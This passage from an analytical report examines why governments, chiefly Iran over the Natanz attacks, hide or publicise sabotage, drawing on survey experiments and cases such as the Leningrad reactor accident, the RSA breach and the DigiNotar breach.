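However, Iran publicly blamed Israel for the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led its past military nuclear work, while Trump was still president. Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh on 27 November 2020, almost two months before Biden took office. Biden had already won, so Iran may have been waiting for the election rather than the inauguration. But The Iran Primer records that Iran usually blamed Israel when its nuclear scientists were killed, which happened five times between 2010 and 2020. A government can call an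 explosion an accident much more plausibly than a murder, so the accusation over Fakhrizadeh does not show that Iran had changed its policy on sabotage.

His death made the next attack harder to play down. Mohsen Rezaee, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, complained in April 2021 that Iran had suffered two explosions and an assassination in less than a year. After Iran began enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January, an unnamed security official had also promised a "decisive response" to any Israeli aggression, whether Israel "admits or denies responsibility" (Crisis Group). After that promise, Iran would have looked weaker if it had blamed an electrical fault.

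Iran's presidential election, due in June 2021, gave politicians another reason to talk. Rouhani could not run again, but he accused his rivals of fearing that a quick deal would lift sanctions before the vote. Zakani, who later became a candidate, used the attack to condemn the security services and accuse officials of making false promises about repairs. The election helps explain this quarrel over the damage, but it is a weaker explanation for the accusation against Israel, because Rouhani's supporters and opponents both endorsed it.

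Rivalry between agencies could have pushed Rouhani's government towards admitting sabotage, because a bomb embarrassed the Revolutionary Guards, who were responsible for security at Natanz, while an electrical fault would have embarrassed the Atomic Energy Organization. First Vice-President Eshaq Jahangiri publicly asked which body was supposed to stop Iran's enemies, without naming the Guards. But the same rivalry existed in 2020, when the government did not quickly admit sabotage.

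The Vienna talks and the Israeli leaks therefore best explain the difference. The talks, which the change of president made possible, gave Iran more to gain from an accusation in 2021, and the leaks made a false account harder to maintain.

### Matching the explanations to the stages

No single motive covers both years, and Iran's reasons seem to have changed even within a single day in April 2021.

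| Stage | Best explanation | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2020: "incident" at an unfinished building | Standing at home | Officials may not yet have known the cause |
| 3 July to 22 August 2020: cause withheld | Avoiding retaliation | A real investigation would look similar |
| 23 August 2020: sabotage, with no state blamed | Avoiding retaliation | Iran could have stayed silent for longer |
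| 11 April 2021, first statement: an accident | Not knowing what had happened | The same site had suffered sabotage nine months earlier |
| 11 and 12 April 2021: "nuclear terrorism", then Israel accused | Advantages of naming the attacker | Israeli leaks had already made denial difficult |
| After 12 April 2021: damage understated | Standing at home | Iran also wanted to look strong in Vienna |

Some of the evidence for fear of retaliation as a motive in 2020 comes from state media at the time. Davar quotes an unsigned commentary that claimed Iran had so far "prevented the escalation of the crisis" but warned that this might change if Israel or the United States crossed its red lines. DFRLab reported that observers read the official secrecy as a sign that Iran did not want to retaliate soon.

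Iran may also have stayed silent for weeks to keep information from the attacker. Investigators suspected an inside job, and an accomplice might still have been working at Natanz. But by 7 July Iran had revealed through Nour News that it believed the explosion was deliberate, so a guilty employee already had reason to run. Iran continued to withhold other details, such as where the explosives had been, and these would have been more useful to keep secret than its belief that the explosion was deliberate.

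In 2021 Iran found a way to answer an attack without starting a war, which made publicity less dangerous. In the earlier worked example, a leader lost 10 units by retaliating and another 4 if he lied and people found out. Suppose he can satisfy the demand for a response by enriching more uranium instead, so that he loses only 5 by going public and 9 if he lies and people find out. Silence is then better only if the chance of exposure is below 5/9, or about 0.56, compared with 0.71 before. Israeli journalists reported the attack the same day, so the real chance of exposure was probably much higher.

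Iran could have raised enrichment in July 2020 too, but that would have helped Washington's campaign for the arms embargo. In 2021 it could use the additional enrichment as leverage in negotiations. Zarif warned Iranians that Israel wanted to lure them into a "trap" by provoking a reckless response. Raising enrichment let the government claim it had responded while it continued to negotiate.

### Contradictions that served no purpose

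Iran benefited from some of its contradictory statements. When Nour News spoke of a deliberate attack in July 2020, the Foreign Ministry could still say it was too early to confirm anything. This let the government tell Iranians and Israelis what it suspected without having to act. Zarif's caution in April 2021 was probably also deliberate. A letter to the United Nations may later serve as a legal record, so it made sense to promise an investigation in the letter while a spokesman accused Israel at a press conference.

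The cyberattack theory of July 2020 is harder to explain as strategy. Anonymous officials proposed it on 3 July, and on 23 July the Foreign Ministry was still talking about foreign cyberattacks on Iranian facilities. The same day, a member of parliament, Javad Karimi-Ghodousi, blamed a "security breach" at Natanz (Iran Watch, *Iran Says Foreign States Carried out Cyberattacks on Its Infrastructure*, 2020). The Revolutionary Guards had reportedly ruled out a cyberattack. The competing theories made the government look confused without protecting the investigation or calming the public. Officials were most likely guessing because the Security Council had not told them what it knew.

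The first day of the 2021 case also looks more like poor coordination than a plan. The Atomic Energy Organization reported an accident and, hours later, alleged terrorism. If it had intended to accuse someone, reporting an accident first would only have given sceptics an innocent explanation to quote. Its staff probably described the power failure before anyone knew its cause.

Zakani made his statements to embarrass the government, not out of confusion or as part of its strategy. He also claimed that equipment Natanz had once sent abroad for repair came back with 300 pounds of explosives attached. He suggested that a booby-trapped work desk had caused the 2020 explosion. The government had never published a cause for that explosion, so it could not easily correct him. Fereydoon Abbasi, a former head of the Atomic Energy Organization, told reporters that the April explosion was the fifth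 attack on Natanz. Iran had not publicly acknowledged that many.

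## Does silence hold back retaliation, or invite the next attack?

If Fereydoon Abbasi was right that saboteurs had attacked Natanz five times by April 2021, Iran's silence about some of those attacks did not stop the later ones. It may, however, have kept the attacks from starting a war. Silence could calm the present crisis and also encourage another attack.

Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, describe a similar combination in cyber conflict. They found that no state had responded to another state's cyberattack with bombs or missiles. The best-known military reply to hackers was an Israeli strike on a cell belonging to Hamas, which is not a state. Yet cyberattacks had grown more aggressive over two decades, "like a ratchet, not a pendulum". Their account shows that attacks can get worse over time without any one of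 them starting a war, though they do not blame the victims' silence for this.

### How an attacker's denial affects the public

Carson's claim that secrecy reduces the demand for revenge is plausible when the public knows little. Bloch and McManus (2024), in *Denying the Obvious*, tested whether a denial still helps when people can see who was responsible. In three survey experiments, Americans read a fictional news report about an attack that sank two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. In the report, independent observers said the attackers looked like Iranian naval vessels. Some participants then read that Iran's foreign minister had claimed responsibility, and the others read that he had denied it.

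The participants rated four possible responses: public condemnation, sanctions, air strikes, and war with an invasion. Bloch and McManus combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. Iran's denial lowered the score by nearly 14 points. It reduced support for air strikes by 22 per cent and for war by 19 per cent.

When the report named Qatar instead of Iran, the effect was about 50 percent larger, probably because Americans found a friendlier country's denial easier to believe. Bloch and McManus then named Iran again but made the evidence much stronger by adding eyewitnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and journalists' investigations. The effect shrank to less than a quarter of its original size and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

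| Study | Participants | Accused state | Evidence against it | Effect of a denial on support for escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloch and McManus | 954 | Iran | Observers' description of the ships | Nearly 14 points lower |
| Bloch and McManus | 477 | Qatar | Observers' description of the ships | About 21 points lower |
| Bloch and McManus | 492 | Iran | Eyewitnesses, satellite images, intelligence and journalism | Less than 3.5 points lower; not significant |
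| Pischedda and Cheon | 854 | Russia | Agencies and analysts thought Russia the likely culprit | No significant difference |

Bloch and McManus considered three reasons why a denial might calm people. An attacker that hides its role does not openly dare the target to respond, so the target's reputation may suffer less if it does nothing. People may also feel less insulted, or be unsure whom to punish. In the first Iran experiment, uncertainty accounted for about 32 per cent of the effect, reputation for 22 per cent and insult for 10 per cent. In the Qatar experiment, uncertainty accounted for 60 per cent. Even when the evidence against Iran was strongest, its denial made participants less certain that it was guilty, though it no longer made them feel less insulted.

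These percentages are less reliable than the overall effect because Bloch and McManus randomly assigned the denial but could not randomly assign participants' doubts. People who dislike war may be both more likely to believe a denial and less willing to retaliate, which would make uncertainty look more important than it is.

Pischedda and Cheon (2023), in *Does plausible deniability work?*, did not find that denial reduced support for retaliation. Their participants read about an explosion at a NATO base in Poland that was supplying weapons to Ukraine. Russia had earlier warned of "unpredictable consequences", and intelligence agencies thought it was probably responsible but had not ruled out an accident. Some participants read that Russia had denied responsibility, and others that it had claimed responsibility. The two groups did not differ significantly in their support for bombing a Russian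 base in Ukraine or for going to war with Russian forces there.

Russia's nuclear weapons are a more likely explanation for the difference than sample size, since Bloch and McManus found their largest effect with only 477 people. Americans may oppose attacking Russian forces whatever Russia says, so a denial would have little support to reduce. Bloch and McManus expect a smaller effect when the attacker is stronger, and they deliberately chose two states much weaker than the United States. This limits how far their results apply to Iran, whose main enemies are stronger than it is.

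Anger may also lead people to retaliate despite doubts about who is to blame. *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, by Pischedda and Cheon, gives the example of the USS *Maine*, an American warship that sank in Cuba in 1898. It was unclear whether Spain was responsible, but "Remember the Maine" became a rallying cry for war.

*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) surveyed future army officers at the US Military Academy instead of the general public. Peace Research Center Prague's *Research on gray-zone conflicts* gives the sample as 735 cadets. The cadets were more likely to favour escalation after attacks that a state can easily disown, such as cyberattacks or attacks by proxy groups, than after attacks it cannot, but they preferred less intense retaliation for the deniable attacks.

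Sukin and Hedgecock measure escalation from the level of the original attack. On a scale of violence from one to ten, a state that answers a level-two cyberattack with a level-four strike has escalated, while a state that answers a level-eight air raid with a level-seven raid has not, although its response is far more violent. Deniable attacks may therefore lead to more frequent escalation while keeping the violence fairly low.

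### When the target keeps quiet

All these experiments varied what the attacker did or said, so they are only indirect evidence about silence by the target. Every participant given the tanker scenario read about the attack, and none read that the American government was hiding it. Complete concealment by the target should have a stronger effect, because people cannot demand revenge for something they have not heard about. But once the attack is public, the target's silence may calm people less than a denial by the attacker, and might even make them angrier.

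Bloch and McManus offer an analogy that better fits the state that was attacked. A professor who has banned outside reading can ignore a student looking at a phone, because the professor may plausibly not have noticed, but it is harder to ignore a student holding up a newspaper. Likewise, a government that pretends not to know who attacked it may avoid looking weak, even if the pretence isn't fully convincing. Bloch and McManus did not test this idea.

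Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to uncertainty*, came closer to testing the effect of what the target says. In their survey experiment, the target's government announced how certain it was about the attacker, and the accused government did not reply. According to Bloch and McManus, the announced certainty had a large effect on public support for retaliation. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) reports a similar result from 2,025 Americans, who supported retaliation less when the attacker's identity was less certain. The effect depended on which country was under suspicion and on the participants' political party.

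A government that wants to avoid retaliating may therefore not need to hide the attack. It can admit sabotage but say that it does not yet know who was responsible, much as Iran did over Natanz in August 2020. This should work best when people trust their government to tell them what it knows, and many Iranians do not trust theirs to do so.

The participants were also citizens of a democracy. Bloch and McManus think their findings matter most in democracies, where governments respond more to public opinion. They argue that leaders everywhere worry about reputation and insults, so a denial could calm an autocrat as well. But leaders have better intelligence than the public. If doubt about the attacker is the main reason a denial works, it should work less well on the people who decide whether to retaliate.

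### Iran's mysterious fires in July 2025

Iran provides more direct evidence of a government's motives. A few weeks after its 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, fires and explosions damaged blocks of flats, factories and an oil refinery. Officials publicly blamed gas leaks, burning rubbish and old infrastructure. JNS's *Mysterious fires break out across Iran, officials suspect Israel* quotes Tehran's fire and safety chief, Ghodratollah Mohammadi, blaming worn-out equipment and poor gas appliances.

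In private, some officials gave a different explanation. Three of them, including a member of the Revolutionary Guards, spoke to Fassihi and Solomon for The New York Times' *Iranian Officials Suspect Sabotage in String of Mysterious Fires*. All three believed that many of the incidents were sabotage and suspected Israel. A European official also suspected sabotage. The three said the authorities were wary of publicly accusing Israel because Iran "does not want to corner itself into having to retaliate against Israel".

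Iran had good reason to avoid another round of fighting. The war had badly damaged its air defences, missile launchers and military bases, and the ceasefire was fragile. David Barnea, the head of the Mossad, had said in late June that his agency would remain active in Iran.

The officials offered no evidence that Israel had caused any of the incidents, but they described some in detail. According to L'Orient Today's *Iran blames Israel amid wave of fires and explosions*, they said agents had rented a flat in Qom, turned on the gas appliances and left. They also suspected that an attack on a housing complex for judiciary employees was meant to intimidate judges and prosecutors.

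Some of the public explanations were hard to believe. Authorities blamed a gas leak for an explosion at a residential tower in Tehran on 10 July, but Iran International's *Iranian officials suspect sabotage behind string of fires and explosions* (2025) reports that local witnesses said the building was not yet connected to the gas grid. A false explanation does not prove sabotage, since gas cylinders or explosives stored there could have caused the blast.

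Iranians had also just lived through 12 days of bombing. Fars, a news agency close to the state, argued that the war had led people to see an enemy behind every small incident, which it called the "halo effect" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). Fars had an interest in dismissing the rumours, but it may have been partly right. People report more fires when they are frightened, and a city with old gas pipes will have real leaks.

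If the officials sincerely suspected Israeli sabotage and kept quiet to avoid retaliating, their silence served the purpose Carson describes, even if every fire was an accident. But the government may have had no settled view, and the three officials may have been presenting ordinary uncertainty as deliberate restraint.

The government probably had another motive besides avoiding retaliation. Janatan Sayeh, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told The Washington Times that the government was in a "lose-lose" position. It could admit either that it could not maintain its gas pipes or that it could not answer an Israeli attack. The government seems to have thought incompetence less embarrassing than weakness, as Russia did when it blamed a fire for the loss of the *Moskva*.

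The secret lasted only until 23 July, when an American newspaper published the officials' own remarks. Even then, Iran had not officially accused Israel, so its leaders had not committed themselves to respond. They may have gained some of the benefit of silence without much secrecy. No new war began that summer, but nobody can tell whether a public accusation would have caused one.

### Why silence might make attacks cheap

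Restraint that keeps a crisis from escalating also leaves the attacker unpunished. Sukin and Hedgecock warn that backing down may signal to the aggressor that it has "free rein" as long as its attacks stay below a certain level. Responding in kind may not help much, because hackers and proxies are inexpensive and expendable. Harsher retaliation might deter the attacker, but foreign governments and the target's own public may think it excessive.

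Suppose an attacker gains 10 units from destroying a workshop, uses 4 units of resources on the operation, and would suffer 12 units of harm from retaliation. If the target stays silent and the attacker sees only a 10 per cent chance of retaliation, the attacker's expected loss is 5.2, so another attack is worthwhile. A public accusation that does the attacker 2 units of diplomatic harm but leaves the chance of retaliation unchanged raises the expected loss to 7.2, which is still less than the gain. The accusation deters the attacker only if it also raises the chance of retaliation above one in three.

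In this example, attackers do lose less when the target stays silent, but ending the silence is not enough to stop them. To deter attacks, an accusation has to hurt the attacker or make retaliation much more likely. It will do neither if the attacker wants the credit and knows that the target is afraid to fight. Israel probably lost little when Iran accused it in April 2021, because Israeli journalists had already credited it with the attack.

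A silent target can also retaliate in secret. In September 2020 the *New York Times* reported that Iran's supreme leader had blocked any large, direct retaliation against the United States but was allowing cyber operations. Healey and Jervis cite the report as an example of how cyberattacks can relieve pressure for a more violent response. Secret retaliation may deter the original attacker without the public on either side knowing about it, provided the attacker understands why it is being hit.

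### Three attacks on centrifuge sites

Iran's experience in 2020 and 2021 is a rough test of whether publicity deters sabotage. Iran responded fairly quietly to the Natanz explosion of 2 July 2020, and the next known attack on one of its centrifuge sites came 283 days later, on 11 April 2021. This time Iran loudly accused Israel, and attackers struck the centrifuge workshop at Karaj on 23 June, 73 days after the April attack.

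Three attacks give only two intervals, too few to prove anything. If attacks came at random and publicity made no difference, the second interval would be shorter than the first half the time. If publicity doubled the average wait for the next attack, the second interval would still be shorter one time in three. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after learning that the second interval was shorter, raise the chance that publicity makes no difference from 50 to 60 per cent.

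That is weak evidence against deterrence, and it does not show that publicity provoked the Karaj attack. Saboteurs may have been preparing that attack before April, in which case Iran's statements about Natanz could not have caused it. Iran also responded to the Natanz explosion by enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which gave Israel another reason to strike a workshop that made centrifuge parts. The first interval, by contrast, included an American election and a change of president.

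The intervals also depend on which attacks are counted. If the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh on 27 November 2020 counts as an attack on the nuclear program, the first interval splits into 148 days and 135 days. The 148-day gap followed a quiet response. The 135-day gap followed a loud one, in which Iran publicly blamed Israel for his death, but it was only 13 days shorter. Attacks that Iran never disclosed would change the intervals again.

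The record gives little support to the claim that Iran could have protected its centrifuges by complaining publicly. Another attack came within eleven weeks of its loudest accusation up to that point. An attack also followed its quiet response in 2020, though after a longer interval.

### When the war is already open

A government has less reason to hide an attack once the war it feared has started. The United States and Israel began another bombing campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired missiles in return. This time Iran reported damage quickly. On 1 March the head of its Atomic Energy Organization wrote to Grossi at the IAEA that attackers had struck Natanz.

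The IAEA could not confirm this at first. Grossi told the agency's board on 2 March that he had "no indication" of damage to any nuclear installation in Iran. Prothom Alo's *Iran claims Natanz attacked, IAEA says no sign nuclear sites were hit* reports that the agency had tried to contact Iran's nuclear regulator and received no reply. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, insisted the same day that Natanz had been attacked and stressed that it was under IAEA safeguards.

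Iran was right that the site had been a target. Infostart's *Támadás érte Irán natanzi urándúsító üzemét a Nemzetközi Atomenergia-ügynökség szerint* (2026) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security published evidence of damage that Monday. The IAEA reached the same conclusion from satellite images on 3 March. According to Malay Mail (2026), it found recent damage to the entrance buildings of the underground enrichment plant but no further damage to the plant itself, which the June 2025 strikes had already wrecked.

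The date of the strike is less clear. Iran said it happened on Sunday, 1 March. Associated Press' *Satellite images show damage to Iran's Natanz nuclear facility* (2026) compares images from Sunday and Monday and dates the strike to Monday. The images would still be consistent with Iran's date if the satellite passed over on Sunday before the strike. Inspectors have not confirmed the date on site. Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported in June that they still had no access to the bombed sites.

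In July 2025 Iranian officials privately suspected Israel of attacks but avoided accusing it. In March 2026 Iran reported a strike before the IAEA could see any sign of it. Fear of having to retaliate explains this change well, because by March Iran was already retaliating and could no longer preserve the peace by keeping quiet. A complaint might also win it diplomatic support. Russia had called the special board meeting at which Grossi spoke, and had done so at Iran's request.

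The two cases also differ in other ways. In 2025 Iran could blame a gas leak, but nobody would have believed that explanation for damage at Natanz during a bombing campaign. Iran also revealed little by reporting the strike, since the plant was already out of action and the new damage was at its entrances. Russia, though openly at war, still says very little about the bombers it loses. Once war has begun, a government no longer needs to stay silent to avoid it, but it may still want to hide losses that would embarrass it or help its enemy.

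## What hiding an attack costs the target's own defences

A government that hides an attack from its enemy also hides it from people who could prevent the next one or avoid being harmed by it. Families in Oregon, for example, would have stayed away from balloon bombs in 1945 if they had heard of them. Inside a strategic program, secrecy can mean that other sites with the same weakness get no warning and nobody checks the supplier of the sabotaged part. Managers may also blame honest engineers, and allies may go on using the same equipment.

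Governments seldom publish how concealing sabotage affected their defences. The best-documented cases are therefore a reactor accident and two break-ins at private companies. They show how concealment can weaken defences, but not how often this happens after sabotage.

### The accident at Leningrad

On the night of 29 to 30 November 1975, operators at the Leningrad nuclear power plant were shutting down one of Unit 1's two turbines for repair. An operator disconnected the wrong generator, and the reactor shut down automatically. When the operators restarted the reactor, it began to run out of control. A fuel channel melted and radioactive material escaped.

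The reactor was the first RBMK-1000, a design the Soviet government wanted to build in large numbers. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, note that the government approved a second pair of these reactors for Chernobyl within about two days of the accident. Unit 4, one of that pair, exploded on 26 April 1986.

The commission that studied the Leningrad accident understood that the design was at fault and in 1976 called for a faster emergency shutdown system. But the official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the fuel channel. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, concludes that the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had really happened at Leningrad.

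The secretive ministry responsible for nuclear weapons ran the Leningrad plant, while Chernobyl belonged to the energy ministry. According to Yusov and colleagues, the weapons ministry kept the energy ministry's representatives out of the inquiry and would not let them read its papers. In his memoir, Vitaly Borets, a Chernobyl employee who was training at Leningrad, says he went to the control room the next day and asked to see the shift log. He says the staff refused because the plant's director had forbidden them to share such information with the energy ministry's people.

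Secrecy clearly kept Chernobyl's operators ignorant. It is much less certain that better information would have prevented the explosion, because the Soviet nuclear industry also ignored a warning it did circulate about the control rods. The rods of an RBMK had graphite sections below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there could briefly speed up. Pressing the emergency shutdown button could therefore make matters worse, and the IAEA group thinks this probably helped to destroy Unit 4.

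Engineers discovered the effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief engineering organisation told every plant with RBMK reactors that it intended to restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never imposed the restriction, and the matter was apparently forgotten. Since the industry neglected this warning, it might also have neglected an honest report from Leningrad.

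### Who gets the blame

When Soviet experts explained the Chernobyl accident at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, they put almost all the blame on the operators and did not mention the flaw in the control rods. According to Nuclear Engineering International, nuclear professionals abroad endorsed the main points of this account.

The IAEA's advisers had also found it plausible, but in 1992 they withdrew part of it. No rule had banned running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts of heat, for example, though the operators had supposedly broken one. The advisers wrote that their first report would have been different if they had known about the rods. The reactor's designers evidently knew more than the people at the meeting. Within about six weeks of the explosion, they had announced changes that included keeping most of the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core.

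The IAEA group still called critical actions by the operators "most ill judged", and particularly criticised them for changing a test procedure on the spot when the reactor was in an unexpected state. But the official account exaggerated the operators' share of the blame and concealed the designers' share.

If American officials were right, Iran fired scientists over the damage Stuxnet caused at Natanz. Nobody there seems to have known about the worm at the time, but managers could also wrongly blame their staff if a security service found sabotage and did not tell them.

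Evidence of mistrust inside Iran's nuclear and security bodies consists of official acts and unproven claims. In August 2025 Iran's judiciary announced the execution of Rouzbeh Vadi, whom it had convicted of giving Israel information about a nuclear scientist killed in that June's war. The announcement does not prove he was guilty. Two former officials have described much deeper infiltration. Ali Younesi, a former intelligence minister, said in 2021 that the Mossad had penetrated so many institutions that Iranian officials should fear for their lives. Former president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad claimed in 2024 that the head of an Iranian unit for fighting the Mossad had been an Israeli agent. Neither man published proof, and both had fallen out with people still in power.

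Such suspicion could weaken a program even if the stories are false. An engineer who expects to be interrogated after reporting a strange fault may quietly replace the part instead, and investigators then lose both the report and the part.

### A supplier that said too little

Zarif's story of explosives hidden in a centrifuge platform showed how a saboteur can reach a program through one of its suppliers. If the target keeps the discovery secret, the supplier's other customers will go on buying. In a well-documented variation, the supplier itself, the American security company RSA, kept quiet.

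RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a frequently changing number. An employee logging in from outside the office types the number as well as a password, so a thief with only the password cannot get in. On 17 March 2011 RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, disclosed that intruders had stolen "certain information" about SecurID, according to eWeek's *RSA warns SecurID customers of data breach*. He did not say what the information was. Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* quotes the company's assurance that the information "does not enable a successful direct attack" on its customers, although RSA also warned that it might help in a broader attack.

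In late May Lockheed Martin, one of the largest American arms manufacturers, disclosed an attack on its network. ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) reports that RSA confirmed on 2 June that the attackers had used the data stolen in March. RSA then offered new tokens to some customers. Lockheed was already replacing 45,000 of its tokens.

The evidence linking the theft to the attack on Lockheed is fairly strong, since RSA acknowledged the link despite having good reason to deny it. It is less clear that RSA's secrecy contributed to the attack, because Lockheed had known about the theft in outline for two months and could have demanded new tokens. But Lockheed had to judge the danger without knowing what the thieves had. *RSA Breach Fallout?* (2011), a Columbia University blog post written as news of the attack emerged, criticised RSA for withholding this information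 when so many companies and government agencies relied on the tokens. Richard Stiennon, an analyst quoted in Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*, likewise said RSA had not given customers enough information to protect themselves.

RSA could have offered replacement tokens in March without describing the stolen data, but it waited until June. It could argue that a full description would have taught other hackers how to use the data, but that would not explain the delay. Replacing tokens is expensive, and by offering to do so RSA would have admitted that the old ones were no longer safe.

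The damage at Lockheed is also uncertain. The company said it had thwarted the attack, but SC Media's *RSA confirms Lockheed hack linked to SecurID breach* reported that security experts were sceptical. That October, Coviello said only a nation state could have carried out the theft from RSA, but declined to name one (SiliconANGLE, 2011). The NSA and Lockheed later blamed Chinese intelligence for using the stolen data, though Pixel Envy's *Inside the 2011 RSA Breach* treats the episode as an example of how hard attribution is.

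### DigiNotar and its victims in Iran

Secrecy did more obvious harm in the Netherlands that same summer. DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued digital certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Anyone who can forge a certificate for Google can set up a fake Google site that most browsers will accept. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) traces what happened after an intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011.

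The intruder began issuing false certificates on 10 July. DigiNotar discovered some of them on 19 July, when a broken routine check started working again. It cancelled the ones it found and hired outside investigators. On 28 July it learned that somebody in Iran had been checking whether one of the false certificates worked. By the end of the month it believed it had contained the break-in. It had told neither its customers nor the government, and *Operation Black Tulip*, a note from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists this among the main failings.

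DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google. From 4 August somebody used it on a large scale to intercept Google traffic in Iran. The victims' browsers checked the certificate with DigiNotar's server, which confirmed it as valid 654,313 times. The requests came from 298,140 internet addresses, a figure that only roughly indicates the number of people. About 95 per cent of the requests came from Iran.

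The attack came to light on 28 August because Google's Chrome browser made an extra check on Google certificates and warned an Iranian user, who posted the warning on a forum. The Dutch government's computer emergency team heard about it from its German counterpart. Within six days the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers did the same. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

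This is the strongest of the links. If DigiNotar had announced the breach on 19 July and browser makers had reacted as fast as they later did, they would have blocked its certificates by 25 July, ten days before the mass interception began. They might have reacted more slowly if DigiNotar had said it had already dealt with the problem, but an announcement would still have led outsiders to look for certificates it had missed.

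Most of the people harmed were not DigiNotar's customers. A state that conceals sabotage can similarly harm an ally that uses the same controllers or centrifuge parts, and it has less reason to speak up if the ally will bear most of the damage. The comparison is limited because DigiNotar was protecting a business and its intruder wanted to spy. *Black Tulip* found several traces that pointed to an intruder in Iran.

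### Iran's warning about Flame

Iran was unusually open about Flame, a spying program that could copy files, take screenshots and switch on a computer's microphone. On 28 May 2012, Iran's computer emergency team, the Maher center, announced that it had discovered Flame in a notice titled *Identification of a New Targeted Cyber-Attack*. None of the 43 antivirus products the team had tested could detect the program. The notice listed Flame's main components and offered samples to security companies so they could update their products to detect it.

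Iran got a great deal of outside attention almost at once, but not because of the notice. Kaspersky Lab (2012), the Russian security company, had found Flame independently during an investigation prompted by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and published its findings at about the same time as the notice. The case shows that Iran saw an advantage in sharing samples, but not how much the samples helped, because Kaspersky already had its own.

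Outside help was worth having. The Finnish antivirus company F-Secure admitted that its industry had long failed to notice the spread of Stuxnet, Flame and a related spying program called Duqu. Other countries also stood to gain from disclosure. The Iran Primer lists infections in Syria, an Iranian ally, but also in Saudi Arabia and Israel, so any public warning from Iran would have helped its rivals too.

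Iran still did not say whether Flame had done any damage, as Lipin (2012) observed in *Iran Says It Can Destroy Data-Stealing Virus*. The Maher center's notice suggested only that the program might explain recent "mass data loss" in Iran. Defenders elsewhere needed the samples but could manage without a list of Iran's losses. Flame was also easier to admit to than a wrecked centrifuge hall, because it seemed to collect information without causing physical damage and had infected more than 600 targets, according to BBC News' *Flame*.

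### How quickly a secret leaks

A government may refuse to warn its other sites because each additional person who knows the secret might leak it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it in a year. The chance that all *n* people keep the secret for a year is then 0.995 to the power of *n*.

| People told | Chance of a leak within one year | Chance of a leak within five years |
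|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 22% |
| 50 | 22% | 71% |
| 100 | 39% | 92% |
| 500 | 92% | Almost 100% |

The risk of a leak grows with time as well as with the number of people who know. Ten people who must stay silent for five years are as likely to leak as 50 people who must stay silent for one. A government that needs only a few months of secrecy, perhaps to trace a supplier, can therefore tell many more people at the same risk than one that hopes to hide an attack for good.

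Suppose a leak would do the government 10 units of harm and a second successful attack would do it 40. Telling 500 people instead of 50 raises the chance of a leak by 70 percentage points, which adds about 7 units of expected harm in the first year. This is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a second successful attack by more than about 17 points. Telling 100 people adds only 1.7 units, so it is worthwhile if it cuts that chance by a little over 4 points. The government should therefore start with the few people at each site who can do most with the warning, such as the head of security and the engineer who inspects deliveries.

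The real risk of a leak is harder to calculate because people who have just watched colleagues being arrested may all become less loyal at once, which would break the assumption that they act independently. The effect of a leak also depends on who hears it. A newspaper story may force the government to respond, whereas a report to the attacker alone reveals what the investigators know.

### Public silence with private warnings

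A state can say nothing in public and still warn its own sites through classified channels. Iran did this with Flame for a few weeks. The Maher center gave a detection program to selected organisations in the first days of May 2012 and published its notice only at the end of the month. Those organisations could search their computers before the spies learned that anyone was looking.

A detection program suits this approach because people can use it without knowing who attacked or what was lost. A government could also order every site to X-ray the power supplies from one manufacturer and give no reason. But engineers may not take an unexplained order seriously enough, and Chernobyl is again an example. After the Leningrad accident, the authorities required RBMK operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. A later calculation put Unit 4 at the equivalent of eight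 rods about a minute before the explosion. The operators had broken the rule, but nobody had made clear to them that emergency shutdown depended on it. The control room also had no effective display of the figure, which a computer 50 metres away took at least ten minutes to calculate.

Private warnings also depend on agencies being willing to share them. The Soviet weapons ministry withheld an internal report on Leningrad from the energy ministry, even though both served the same government and ran the same type of reactor, and sharing it internally would have revealed nothing to a foreign enemy. A ministry can use secrecy rules to keep its rivals from seeing information that would make it look incompetent, so a government that relies on internal warnings needs someone senior enough to overrule the ministry.

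Acting on a secret warning may expose it. Lockheed could not have replaced 45,000 tokens without its employees noticing, and an attacker with a source at a nuclear site would hear that technicians were opening every crate from one supplier. Warning suppliers is also difficult, because the people who must check their stock often have no security clearance.

The hardest case is an attack with inside help, which Iranian investigators suspected at Natanz in 2020. A warning that reaches the accomplice gives him a chance to flee, destroy evidence or set off any remaining charge early, but if the government warns nobody, innocent staff keep working beside that charge. The government can reduce the danger by searching all its sites at once under the pretext of a safety inspection and explaining afterwards. It can also give each group a slightly different account and see which version reaches the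 enemy, though this takes time and misleads some people about the threat.

The repeated attacks on Natanz do not show whether Iran got this balance wrong. Outsiders would also need to know what Iran told its engineers and guards after each attack, which it has not published.

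## How much of an attack on an AI program could be hidden

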